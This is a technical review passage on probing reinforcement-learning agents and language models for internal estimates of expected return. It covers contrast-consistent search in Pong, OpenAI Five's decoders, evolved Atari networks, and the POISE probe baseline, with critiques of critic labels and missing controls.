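An ordinary probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn to compute the answer itself. Dumas and colleagues also tried an unsupervised probe, which gets no labels and searches for a quantity that obeys certain rules. They adapted contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced to find out what language models represent as true. The method pairs a question answered "yes" with the same question answered "no". A linear probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Laurito, Maiya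 and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, write the loss for each pair as

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, but the second term would then be 0.25.

A two-player game also provides natural pairs, because each position can be shown from either player's point of view. Pong is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If a position is worth v to one player, it is worth −v to the other. The loss for the Pong probe therefore has the form

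(v₁ + v₂)² + λ × (penalty for uninformative values)

where v₁ and v₂ are the probe's outputs for the two views and λ is the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, a probe could reach a perfect score by answering 0 for every position. Dumas and colleagues let two agents play each other, recorded both views at every step, and trained probes on the activations of different layers.

### Why the probe found the ball

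The probe found a value-like direction in the critic's late layers, but only with some versions of the penalty. This is a useful check that the method can work, though an unsurprising one because the critic's last layer feeds directly into its value output.

In the actor, the probe detected which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Changing the penalty weight didn't help much, and the same features dominated the middle layers.

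Which side the ball is on satisfies the probe's main rule just as well as value does. A ball on one player's side is on the far side from the opponent's point of view, so a probe that outputs +1 for "my side" and −1 for "the other side" always gives opposite outputs for the two players.

The penalty can be high for an accurate value estimate. Suppose the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty for each view is (1 − |v|)². In a nearly even rally, the true values might be 0.1 and −0.1, for a total penalty of 1.62, while the ball-side probe has a penalty of 0. A value probe could avoid the penalty by scaling its outputs to −1 or 1, but then it would show only who was ahead, not by how much.

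Hänni, who also worked on the Pong study, had described the general problem in an earlier essay on finding concepts by the relations they satisfy. Hänni proposed searching a model for its preferences between lotteries, using the rules that rational preferences obey, but warned that ranking lotteries by the expected amount of anything would satisfy the same rules.

When several features fit, contrast-consistent search tends to find the one that differs most between the two members of a pair. Laurito and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem in language models by adding one random word to half of their prompts and a different one to the rest. The probes were supposed to learn whether a statement about a film review was true, but they were right only 53% of the time, compared with 94% for a supervised probe. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) suggests that the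 method's results come largely from the contrast pairs and that the consistency term may not matter much.

Laurito and colleagues raised the accuracy to 77% by sorting the pairs into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately. This would probably not work in Pong, because the clusters are based on the average of each pair's activations. The ball's side, like value, changes sign between the two views, so it cancels out of that average. One could instead group positions by the ball's side and direction and normalize within each group. Dumas and colleagues think this might be feasible in Pong but hard in games with many prominent features. They tried some normalization but never tested their implementation thoroughly.

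An actor needs the ball's position to move the paddle, so that position would probably dominate its activations whether or not they also encoded value. The unsupervised probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that the actor lacked a value estimate.

### What the supervised probe learned

Supervised probes recovered value from the actor, but their labels came from the critic's value head, not from the returns. Dumas and colleagues noticed that this critic evaluated positions poorly, predicting mostly even values until the ball had passed the agent.

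A probe could match much of that output by detecting whether the ball was behind a paddle. In Pong the paddles only move up and down, so the ball reaches the areas behind them only after a player has missed it, and even a linear probe on the raw pixels could detect this. The study didn't compare probes on the actor with probes on the pixels or on an untrained network, so the result doesn't show that the actor had computed anything like value.

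Dumas and colleagues also did not measure how well any of their probes agreed with the critic or with actual discounted returns. They relied on videos of the probes' outputs during play. They had trained other agents, whose actor and critic shared a network, but did not inspect them. Comparing those agents with the ones they probed could have shown how much of the value information in a policy's layers comes from the value loss. Garcin and colleagues later made such a comparison in Procgen, using returns instead of a critic's output.

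One reader suggested editing the game so that the paddle misses the ball by increasing distances. This would be a good test because the expected return could change while the ball's side and direction stayed the same. A probe that detected only the ball's side and direction would then give the same output every time.

In notes that accompany the study, Klassert proposes a method for single-player games, which have no opponent's view to use as a contrast. It collects episodes from a policy and several noisier versions of it, then fits linear probes to the activations. The loss could compare the probe's outputs with actual returns, or check that each output equals the next reward plus the discounted output at the next step. Both options use the true rewards, which the same reader called "cheating", and would bring back the risk that the probe learns to predict return by itself. A third option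 uses no rewards and only requires the probe to rate the original policy above its noisier versions in every state, but a probe could do this by detecting how noisy the policy is.

### How wrong a critic can be

Labels from a value head are a concern because critics can be inaccurate. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested critics on simulated walking and hopping robots, using PPO and a related algorithm. The critics matched their training targets well, even in states they had not trained on, but their predictions in those new states differed from the true value by about 50%.

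These two findings are compatible because the targets contain the critic's own earlier predictions. PPO usually computes the target for a state by adding the estimated advantage to the old value estimate. Suppose the old critic is too low by 10 in every state of a very long task. With the settings that Ilyas and colleagues used, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the error that remains in the target is

10 × γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γλ) ≈ 8.3

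A new critic could therefore match its targets perfectly and still be 8.3 too low. In the states used for training, the critics' errors were small even when Ilyas and colleagues compared the predictions with actual returns. The large errors appeared in new states, where researchers would normally want to test a probe.

A critic doesn't have to be accurate to be useful in training. Agents trained with a learned critic earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without any baseline, even though the critics reduced the noise in the updates much less than a nearly exact value function did. The critic's errors are a problem for a probing study, however, because a probe trained on the critic's output learns them too. And if the actor contains a better estimate than the critic, measuring it against the critic makes the difference look like the actor's error.

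Critics still have this problem. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trained a language model on math problems, with a reward only at the end. They estimated the true value of a partial answer by having the model complete it many times and measuring how often it succeeded. The chance of success often changed sharply from one step to the next, while the critic's prediction stayed almost flat. The same mismatch occurred in FrozenLake, a simple maze game, and was worse in larger mazes.

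They trace part of the problem to the loss. With no discounting and no reward before the end, every step of an answer has the same target, R, if λ = 1. The average squared error over the answer then splits into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of the predictions

where v̄ is the critic's average prediction for that answer. Suppose the true values at two steps are 0.2 and 0.8 and the answer turns out to be correct, so R = 1. Predicting the true values gives an error of 0.34, while predicting 0.5 at both steps gives 0.25. Over all possible answers, the true values still have the lowest average error, but a critic trained on limited data may not get there. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring steps produce similar updates, which can pull their predictions together. Training the critic on only a few well-separated steps per answer reduced its error by 11–36%,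 depending on the position in the answer.

*Privy to the Foil* (2026) found that a PPO critic's mean squared error generally grew as an answer got longer, reaching about 0.15. That corresponds to a typical error of almost 0.4 in a probability.

The Pong critic's flat predictions could be another example of this flattening. They could also be partly correct, since two strong players may have nearly equal chances for most of a rally. But a player's value should drop once they can no longer reach the ball, before it gets past them. Playing out many continuations from saved positions would show how late the critic's predictions change and provide better labels for the probe.

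### Decoders for OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five is a much more capable agent, and researchers trained decoders to predict real game events from its activity. In April 2019 it beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building in each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Five copies of one network control the five heroes. Each copy receives about 16,000 numbers describing the game and feeds them into an LSTM, a layer whose state carries information from one step to the next. The network computes its action scores from this 4,096-unit state.

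In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) tested whether the LSTM state contains information about future events. They trained decoders, which are small probes with hidden layers, to predict from the state events such as the fall of a tower, or rewards such as those for kills.

Getting labels was difficult because OpenAI trained the agent on slices of about 34 seconds (256 steps) without waiting for games to end. Most slices therefore didn't show whether a tower would fall a minute later. Raiman and colleagues solved this in the way that critics do, by using the decoder's own prediction at the end of a slice as a stand-in for the rest of the game. Within a slice, they worked backwards with two rules:

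- For an event, yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ), where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise.
- For a reward, yₜ = γyₜ₊₁ + xₜ, where xₜ is the reward.

The discount factor was 1 − 1/900, which gives a time horizon of about two minutes. If a tower will fall in 60 seconds, the label is about 0.61. If no tower falls during a slice and the decoder outputs 0.6 at the end of the slice, the label at the start is about 0.45.

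The second rule is the definition of discounted return, applied to one kind of reward. So the kill decoder learned to predict part of the agent's return, but over a much shorter horizon than the agent's 14 minutes. Raiman and colleagues used no discount for the probability of winning, which is also an expected return if the only reward is 1 for a win.

### What the decoders predicted

Raiman and colleagues trained decoders on versions of the agent from different stages of training and tested them on 1,000 games of self-play. They measured recall, the share of events that a decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms. Predictions of which buildings the enemy would destroy improved through the last version, number 56,000, while predictions of the agent's own attacks on buildings peaked at about version 10,000. Decoders for later versions tended to make their first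 correct prediction earlier.

The improvement suggests that training made future events easier to read from the LSTM state. However, the later versions were also better players, and skilled play may be more predictable. Raiman and colleagues avoided this problem for the probability of winning by replaying a single game against the world champions through different versions of the agent. The early versions were less confident, and the later ones came to agree with the agent that had played the game. But one game isn't enough to tell whether the probabilities they agreed on were accurate.

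Raiman and colleagues conclude that OpenAI Five plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game against the champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to take them. By then the decoders also predicted attacks on towers inside the enemy base, and those attacks began 29 seconds later. In another game, the decoders predicted an attack on a base tower until an enemy hero arrived to defend it.

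Berner and colleagues describe a case in which two heroes attacked a tower and the decoders predicted a rising chance that each would help destroy it. When enemy heroes chased them away, the prediction fell to zero, although computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower half a minute later. The decoders had therefore picked up something about each hero's own part in the attack, not just whether the tower would fall.

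None of this requires the agent to store a plan. A hero's position, its direction of movement and the health of a nearby tower may be enough to predict an attack, and all three can be worked out from the agent's input. Berner and colleagues note that inexperienced spectators can often tell which team is ahead. To show that the LSTM state makes the future easier to predict, Raiman and colleagues would have needed to train the same kind of decoder on the raw observations. To show that the state contained a plan, they would also have needed to compare decoders on states with similar positions but different later actions.

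### Which training signals reached the LSTM

The decoders could also have succeeded because someone trained the LSTM to make these predictions. According to Berner and colleagues, the prediction outputs differed in this respect:

| Output | Effect on the LSTM's training |
|---|---|
| State value | Full value loss, with a weight between 0.25 and 1.0 |
| Probability of winning | A very small gradient |
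| Other predictions, such as buildings and wealth rank | None |

The software blocked the gradient from the outputs in the last row, so their prediction errors changed only the decoders, not the LSTM. Their success is therefore better evidence about the agent than the win predictions are. The win predictor did send a small gradient into the LSTM, which Berner and colleagues attribute to historical reasons. They do not report results without it.

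The critic is a more serious problem for all the decoders. OpenAI Five's value estimate was a linear function of the LSTM state. Berner and colleagues write that the value function and policy "share a network and share gradients", so the value loss shaped the policy's features, as it did in the Procgen agents with a shared trunk.

The value loss would also have encouraged the LSTM to represent many of the events that the decoders predicted. Destroying an enemy tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5 points, a barracks earned 6, and winning earned 5. OpenAI subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's, so a hero's reward fell when its team lost a building. The value head therefore needed information about both sides' future attacks to predict return.

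The value loss is a likely source of the long-range information in the LSTM state, given that OpenAI passed gradients back through only 16 steps, or about two seconds of play. The policy update could still learn from distant consequences through the advantage, but the advantage is a single number that makes an action more or less likely. The value loss directly trained the LSTM state to predict rewards many minutes away. The policy may also have needed some of this information to choose actions, and the experiment can't separate the two sources.

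So although OpenAI trained most of the decoders without affecting the agent, their success doesn't show whether a policy that never had a critic would encode expected return. The Pong actor was closer to such a policy because the value loss never reached its layers, but the labels and measurements in that experiment were too weak. A better Dota 2 experiment would block the value head's gradient, as OpenAI did with the building predictors', give the critic its own network to keep training effective, and then train decoders on the actor's LSTM. Training the actor on sampled returns alone would also remove the influence of a critic's advantages.

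### Did OpenAI Five use the predictions?

Some of the decoders did affect how OpenAI Five played, but through programs outside the policy network. One hand-written program used the predicted wealth ranks to decide which hero should buy items for the team. Another used the win predictor to choose heroes before a game. It looked up the chance of winning for each of 4,900,896 possible match-ups and picked the hero that did best against the opponent's strongest replies. This program clearly chose actions by expected return, but programmers wrote that rule, so it doesn't show that the network does anything similar when it moves a hero.

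The agent's style of play hints more strongly that its policy encodes expected return. Berner and colleagues report that it pressed its attacks in large battles when it was well ahead, and avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. So the policy must have responded to something that distinguishes good positions from bad ones. That could be an estimate of return, or it could be the difference in the teams' gold or levels, which affects who would win a fight.

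Raiman and colleagues did not test whether changing the LSTM state changes the agent's behaviour. An experiment could alter the state slightly to raise the predicted chance of winning, then check whether a team that is behind starts to pick fights. The controls should include the usual random directions and changes that raise the decoded gold or levels without affecting the predicted chance of winning. Because the altered state would carry over to later steps, the experiment would need to measure behaviour both immediately and after the LSTM has received new observations.

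## Policies found by evolution strategies and genetic algorithms

In OpenAI Five, a critic influenced the policy through both the value loss and the advantages. Evolutionary methods use neither. They favour random weight changes that score well, so if a policy found this way encodes expected return, the encoding did not come from a critic.

### One evolution strategies update

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, describe a simple version of the algorithm:

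1. Make N copies of the network and add random noise σεₙ to the weights of copy n. Each entry of εₙ comes from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the noise.
2. Run each copy on the task and record its total reward, Rₙ.
3. Subtract the average score from each Rₙ and divide by the standard deviation, which gives Zₙ.
4. Move the original weights by the average of the perturbations, each multiplied by its Zₙ:

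θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σₙ Zₙεₙ

Suppose a policy has two weights. Weight A controls what the agent does in room A, weight B controls what it does in room B, and every episode passes through both rooms. Four copies get these perturbations (whole numbers for simplicity):

| Copy | Noise on weight A | Noise on weight B | Score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 12 | +1.21 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 10 | +0.73 |
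| 3 | −1 | +1 | 4 | −0.73 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1.21 |

The average of Z times the noise is 0.97 for weight A and 0.24 for weight B, so with α = 0.1, weight A rises by 0.097 and weight B by 0.024. Weight A's increase is about four times weight B's, which matches their effects on the score. Raising weight A instead of lowering it adds 8 to the score, while doing the same with weight B adds 2. The algorithm found this ratio without any record of what happened in either room.

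REINFORCE gives every action the return that followed it, but these methods score the whole episode with a single number. If each episode ended with an extra reward of 100, the value of both rooms would rise by 100 (without discounting), but the update would not change.

### What selection can teach a network

With small noise and many copies, the average update follows the gradient of expected return, as it does in REINFORCE. The result for softmax tables therefore applies here too, except that evolution strategies also change the average logit in a state, which REINFORCE never does. Every weight receives noise, but the average logit has no effect on the score, so it drifts at random in a way unrelated to V(s).

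In a neural network, selection can still favour an estimate of return if it improves behaviour. In the earlier game with cash offers, an agent earns more if it can judge how much it would get by continuing. Copies whose noise improves this judgement tend to score higher, so the weights move towards them. But selection won't correct an error in the estimate that never changes a decision, because the error doesn't affect the score.

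Genetic algorithms use even less information. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) evolved networks with over four million weights to play Atari games. Each of about 1,000 networks played a full episode, and the ones with the highest scores became parents. To make each new network, the algorithm copied a randomly chosen parent and added noise to its weights. It also carried the best network over unchanged to the next generation. The algorithm used only the ranking of the scores to choose parents, so the margin by which a network outscored the others did not affect its chance of reproducing.

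On 13 games, the genetic algorithm did roughly as well as DQN, which learns action values. In Skiing and Venture, it typically beat DQN's final score within one generation, so the winning networks were still random or nearly random. If a probe could decode return from such a network, the information would have come from random features of the screen.

### The Atari Model Zoo

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo*, collected agents from seven algorithms so that researchers could compare what the networks had learned. The agents played 55 games, and all had the same three convolutional layers, followed by different outputs:

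| Algorithm | Outputs |
|---|---|
| A2C, IMPALA | Action probabilities and state value |
| DQN, Ape-X, Rainbow | Action values, or a distribution over returns |
| Evolution strategies, genetic algorithm | One score per action |

The team examined the first layer's weights, made videos of every neuron's activity during play, and searched for the image patches that most strongly activated particular neurons. They also generated artificial images to maximize a neuron's activity, but their examples of these images come from DQN and Rainbow, which are value-based agents.

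The evolved networks differed from the gradient-trained ones from the first layer onwards. Gradient-trained agents sometimes had filters that resembled edge detectors, while the evolved filters were less regular, even in agents that played competitively. Each network received the current frame and the three before it. The gradient-trained networks with reported results for this comparison put more weight on the current frame, but the evolved ones did not. Weight decay, which shrinks unneeded weights, can't fully explain the difference, because the agents trained with evolution strategies also used it.

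In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, one neuron in an Ape-X agent tracked the submarine's position. The team found no such specialised neuron in the evolved agents, whose activity seemed more spread out. This comparison has little bearing on whether evolved agents encode return, because the team judged it from watching videos and because a linear probe can read information that is spread over many neurons.

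In Seaquest, the agents trained by evolution strategies, the genetic algorithm and A2C all dived to the bottom and shot until their oxygen ran out, while the value-based agents behaved in more sophisticated ways. A2C's network had a value output, so this difference in behaviour did not exactly match the division between agents with and without a critic. Remaining oxygen limits how much more reward an agent that never surfaces can collect, so a probe could predict its return well from the oxygen gauge.

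A brief literature search found no study that probes an evolved policy for return or advantage, though one may exist. The Atari Model Zoo contains most of what such a study would need. It includes hidden activations from 2,500 steps of play for each saved agent, copies of the networks from before training, and agents saved when they reached human-level scores, which would help control for skill. It also includes the console's 1,024 bits of memory at each step, which hold the true state of the game. A researcher could run the agents for more episodes and compare probes on evolved and A2C networks, with the usual controls.

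### Hints from other evolved networks

The closest result concerns reward that is already in view. In *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* (2020), evolved agents explored an environment where a bright square marked the reward. The reward counted towards the networks' fitness but was never given to them as an input. Some networks had neurons that fired when the square was visible and were silent or negative when it was not. Other networks had no apparent reward neurons.

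A neuron that detects a reward cue doesn't necessarily forecast return. A neuron that forecasts return should become more active as the agent approaches a reward it has learned to expect, even before the reward square comes into view. It should also respond less to the same square when the agent can't reach it.

Evolution can produce internal representations without a training signal that directly rewards them. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) evolved two kinds of small network to categorize objects. They define a representation as an internal model of the environment that can guide an agent even without sensory information, and they measure it using information theory. As the networks evolved, their capacity to represent their environment increased, but they represented features of the environment, not return.

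Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) is a limiting case. Its agent had a vision network that compressed each frame, a memory network that predicted what would come next, and a controller that chose the actions. An evolution strategy found the controller's weights. The controller was a single linear layer,

a = Wx + b

where x holds the outputs of the vision and memory networks. It had no hidden layer of its own to probe. Its outputs are weighted sums of x, so a linear probe on them can't predict return better than a linear probe on x. Any value information would have to be in x already, as a by-product of learning to compress and predict observations.

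This limit disappears when evolution also shapes the other parts. *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019) used a genetic algorithm to train the vision, memory and controller components together, over a million weights in total. The agent seemed to rely most on its memory when predicting future observations was useful. Probing the memory for return in both kinds of agent could show whether selecting for score adds information about return that learning to predict observations does not.

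### Predicting a policy's return from outside

In evolution strategies, a copy's score estimates how good the whole policy is. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, write this quantity as V(θ), the expected return of a policy with weights θ, averaged over the starting states. V(s), by contrast, is the expected return of one policy from a given state s. An outside observer may be able to predict V(θ) accurately even if the policy contains no estimate of V(s).

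In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) built such an outside evaluator. They measured the average return of each policy in a collection, then trained the evaluator to predict that return from the actions the policy would take in response to a few artificial observations, called probing states. The probing states are the same for every policy and are trained together with the evaluator's weights, so the evaluator also learns which observations are most informative.

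Their simplest test used an environment with two states and two actions, where a policy is just two numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. The evaluator received these numbers directly. After training on some of 40 random policies, it could predict the returns of the others. The two probabilities can't also store a separate value estimate, so the information about which actions yield high returns was in the evaluator.

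In two simulated robotics tasks, Faccio and colleagues could clone the behaviour of a near-optimal policy from its actions in only a few learned probing states, three for Swimmer and five for Hopper. The evaluator uses only a policy's outputs, so it can also evaluate policies with a different architecture. It serves as a critic during training, since training adjusts each policy's actions to raise the predicted score, but it never estimates the value of the agent's current state.

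A probing study that pools activations from many policies could confuse a policy's average return with V(s), the expected return from a given state. Suppose half the policies always earn about 10 and the other half about 100. A probe that only tells the two groups apart would predict return very well, yet its output would never change during an episode. Researchers looking for V(s) should therefore measure how well the probe predicts differences in return between states under one fixed policy.

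### Language models tuned by evolution

Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to eight billion parameters, a scale at which researchers had long assumed the method would be impractical. Each update used only 30 copies of the model, each with different weights. The copies always picked their most likely next token, so differences in score came only from the weights. Each copy received one reward per complete response, with no signal about which part was good.

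In Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target, evolution strategies improved a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while PPO reached 20.1% and GRPO at most 32.5%. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports a much smaller gap for a newer four-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same task. Evolution strategies reached 75.1% after 100 updates, and GRPO reached 74.5%.

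But the two methods changed the models' weights very differently. After training on Countdown, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. GRPO left 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 3.8% for evolution strategies. The two changes were nearly at right angles, yet models halfway between the two solutions still performed well.

Hoy and colleagues explain most of this as a random walk. If changing the weights in some direction doesn't affect the score, the noise in that direction is unrelated to Z. The average of the noise is then rarely exactly zero, and what remains accumulates from one update to the next. If nearly all directions are like this, the expected squared distance after T updates is

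α²Td / N

where d is the number of weights. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and d at about four billion, the formula gives 7,500, or a distance of about 87. The measured distance was 87.28. After three more tasks and 300 more updates, the formula gives 173, and so did the measurement.

A probe that reads expected reward from such a model would need two additional controls. The first is the original model, because most of what the fine-tuned model represents was there before fine-tuning. The second is the original model plus random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning update, because noise alone can change how easily a probe reads the activations. Only a difference from both would be good evidence that selection for reward had contributed.

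The noise can also harm the model's other abilities. After training on all four tasks, the model tuned by evolution strategies had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model had risen slightly. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in smaller models. On an instruction-following test, however, Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies improved the score and GRPO slightly lowered it.

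### Does evolution teach a model to predict its success?

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested for something close to a value estimate in models' answers, not their activations. They asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected return for a question is the chance of answering it correctly, and the model's "yes" or "no" is a coarse report of that chance.

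They scored these reports by how much more often the model said "yes" to questions it answered correctly than to questions it got wrong. Their measure converts both rates to positions on a normal distribution and subtracts one from the other. A score of 0 means that the reports are uninformative, and 1 is moderate. They then tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters by evolution strategies, using different rewards:

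| Rewarded behaviour | Self-assessment score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.20 | 42.9% |
| Correct answers | 0.24 | 44.2% |
| Accurate self-assessment | 0.65 | 35.7% |
| Both | 0.93 | 41.9% |

Selection ordinarily acts only on return, which here means rewarding correct answers. Doing so barely improved the model's self-assessment, but it barely improved the answers either, so this is a weak test of whether better performance brings better forecasts. The model may also have had an estimate that it didn't report. Even before tuning, when a correctly answered question was paired with a wrongly answered one, the model gave "yes" a higher probability for the correctly answered question in 67% of pairs.

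When the team first rewarded only accurate self-assessment, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, so its expected return was almost always zero and easy to predict. The score of 0.65 comes from a second attempt with a different learning rate. As with the Procgen and Dota 2 agents, return can become more predictable simply because the policy has changed.

Evolution wasn't essential for the gain in self-assessment, since GRPO raised the score to 0.70. To find out which of the evolved model's weight changes mattered, Park and colleagues added only the largest 10% of them to the original model. This raised the score from 0.20 to 0.75, about three quarters of the full gain. With the largest 40%, the score reached 0.94. They suggest that a specialised subnetwork may be responsible for self-assessment.

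The random walk could also explain the result. If each weight's change is mostly noise, plus a tiny useful part spread evenly over the network, a large change is slightly more likely to go in the useful direction than against it. The largest 10% of the changes would therefore contain about 44% of the useful part, and the largest 40% about 87%, even if no weight was special. Repeating the tuning with different noise would help to decide between the explanations, because a specialised subnetwork should appear among the largest changes both times.

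## Language models whose hidden states predict their own reward

Many developers train language models with GRPO, a critic-free method that compares several answers to the same prompt. A program typically gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the model's chance of answering correctly. Choi and colleagues found that a linear probe can predict this chance from the model's hidden states and the randomness of its output, accurately enough to replace a critic during training.

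### The group average as a baseline

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths question and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO uses their average, 0.25, as its estimate of the question's value. Subtracting this average from each reward leaves +0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards, 0.43, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

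A similar method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), subtracts the average reward of the other answers, which gives +1 and −0.33 in this example. These are GRPO's figures before division, multiplied by 4/3, so the division is the main difference between the methods. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of simulated random events. GRPO pushed the predictions to the lowest or highest value available, but without the division they were accurate. A GRPO-trained model's written estimate of its chances may therefore be unreliable even if its hidden states hold better information.

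GRPO uses the group average for one update and then discards it, and never trains the model to predict it. The average is also noisy. If a model gets a question right half the time, the average of eight answers is typically off by 0.18. More answers per question would help, but they leave room for fewer questions in each batch. Choi and colleagues show that, for a given baseline, the variance of the update is

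(W + mD) / B

where B is the total number of answers, m is the number per question, W is the variance among answers to the same question and D is the variance among questions. The variance is lowest with one answer per question, which leaves no group to average. A PPO critic avoids this problem, but it is usually as large as the policy and roughly doubles the cost of training.

### How POISE works

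The alternative that Choi and colleagues propose, POISE (policy optimization with internal state value estimation), gets its baseline from a linear probe. For the model Qwen3-4B, the probe's input is 5,123 numbers. They consist of the hidden states at layer 19 averaged over the last ten tokens of the prompt, the same average for the last ten tokens of the reasoning, and three averages of the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. After a short warm-up, each training step runs as follows:

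1. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a program grades them.
2. The probe predicts the prompt's expected reward twice, once from each answer's features.
3. The prediction from answer 2 becomes the baseline for answer 1, and vice versa.
4. A clipped update like PPO's changes the model's weights.
5. The algorithm refits the probe on recent data, pairing each answer's features with the other answer's reward.

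The last step leaves out an answer's own reward because the probe should estimate how often the model solves the problem. If the target included that reward, the probe could reduce its error by detecting whether that answer was correct. With more than two answers, the target is the average reward of all the other answers.

The swap in step 3 keeps the updates unbiased, since a baseline must not depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from. Suppose the probe could use an answer's hidden states to predict exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. If each answer's baseline came from its own hidden states, every advantage would be zero and the model would stop learning. In a test on competition maths, Qwen3-4B scored 25.8 before training and 50.1 after POISE, but only 40.7 when each answer's baseline came from its own hidden states.

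Choi and colleagues argue that the choice of target makes the probe predict the prompt's value instead of verifying the reasoning. This is only partly true, because a correct answer is evidence that the prompt is easy. Suppose a model solves half its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that could detect only whether the answer was correct would learn to predict 0.82 for correct answers and 0.18 for wrong ones. These predictions would correlate at 0.8 with the true values.

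### The probe against a critic

Before using the probe in training, Choi and colleagues compared it with separately trained critics on four models and five datasets, covering maths, coding, tool use and instruction following. They started each critic as a copy of the policy and trained all its weights, except for the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, where they trained only a small set of added weights. The probe and the critic were trained on the same 4,096 examples, and the researchers compared their predictions on new prompts with the average reward of eight answers to each.

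The probe's predictions correlated more strongly with reward than the critic's in 18 of the 20 combinations and had lower average error in 16. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation on one maths dataset was 0.870 for the probe and 0.676 for the critic. On coding, it was 0.612 for the probe and 0.056 for the critic.

However, the critic received only the prompt, while the probe also had access to an answer. In a separate maths test, a probe on the prompt's hidden states alone reached a correlation of 0.569, lower than the critic's 0.676. The probe started from the same model's representations as the critic, so the critic's near-zero result on coding also suggests that it failed to learn from so few examples.

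For the main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained two models on 92,000 prompts from six domains, including maths, code, science and logic. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, was the main competitor. The average scores on 17 benchmarks were:

| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
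| PPO with a full-size critic | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

RLOO is the closest comparison because it differs from POISE only in using the other answer's actual reward where POISE uses a prediction. Using predictions added about 1.6 points on each model.

The probe's accuracy also stayed stable as the policy changed and its average reward in training rose from about 0.45 to 0.65. Choi and colleagues checked this every 40 steps by comparing the probe's predictions for Qwen3-4B with the average reward of eight answers. The information therefore remained available, but the model may have changed how it represents it, since POISE keeps refitting the probe.

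These results show that the probe provides a good baseline, but its output affects the policy only through the advantages, so the results don't show that the policy uses a value estimate to choose its words.

### Entropy and difficulty

POISE shows that a model's activations and output probabilities contain enough information for a value estimate, but the model may not compute one. To find out which information matters, Choi and colleagues fitted probes to different inputs from Qwen3-4B on maths problems:

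| Input to the probe | Correlation with average reward |
|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.494 |
| Hidden states from the prompt | 0.569 |
| Average token entropy | 0.780 |
| Hidden states from the reasoning | 0.821 |
| Both kinds of hidden state and entropy | 0.834 |

Entropy alone accounts for about 61% of the variance in average reward, and adding thousands of hidden-state features raises this to 70%. Entropy is a property of the model's output probabilities, so a hidden value estimate isn't needed to explain most of the probe's success. Models often have lower entropy on problems they can solve.

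The choice of layer made little difference. The full probe still reached a correlation of 0.807 when it used hidden states from layer 1, where the network has done little processing. One would expect this if the probe relied mostly on entropy and the hidden states added some information about the problem's topic or wording.

Hidden states from the prompt provide a cleaner test because the model computes them before it writes any of its answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on these states to predict how often a model would solve a competition maths problem. For two Qwen maths models, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual success rates, higher than the 0.47 for a model that used only word frequencies in the question and the 0.27 for question length.

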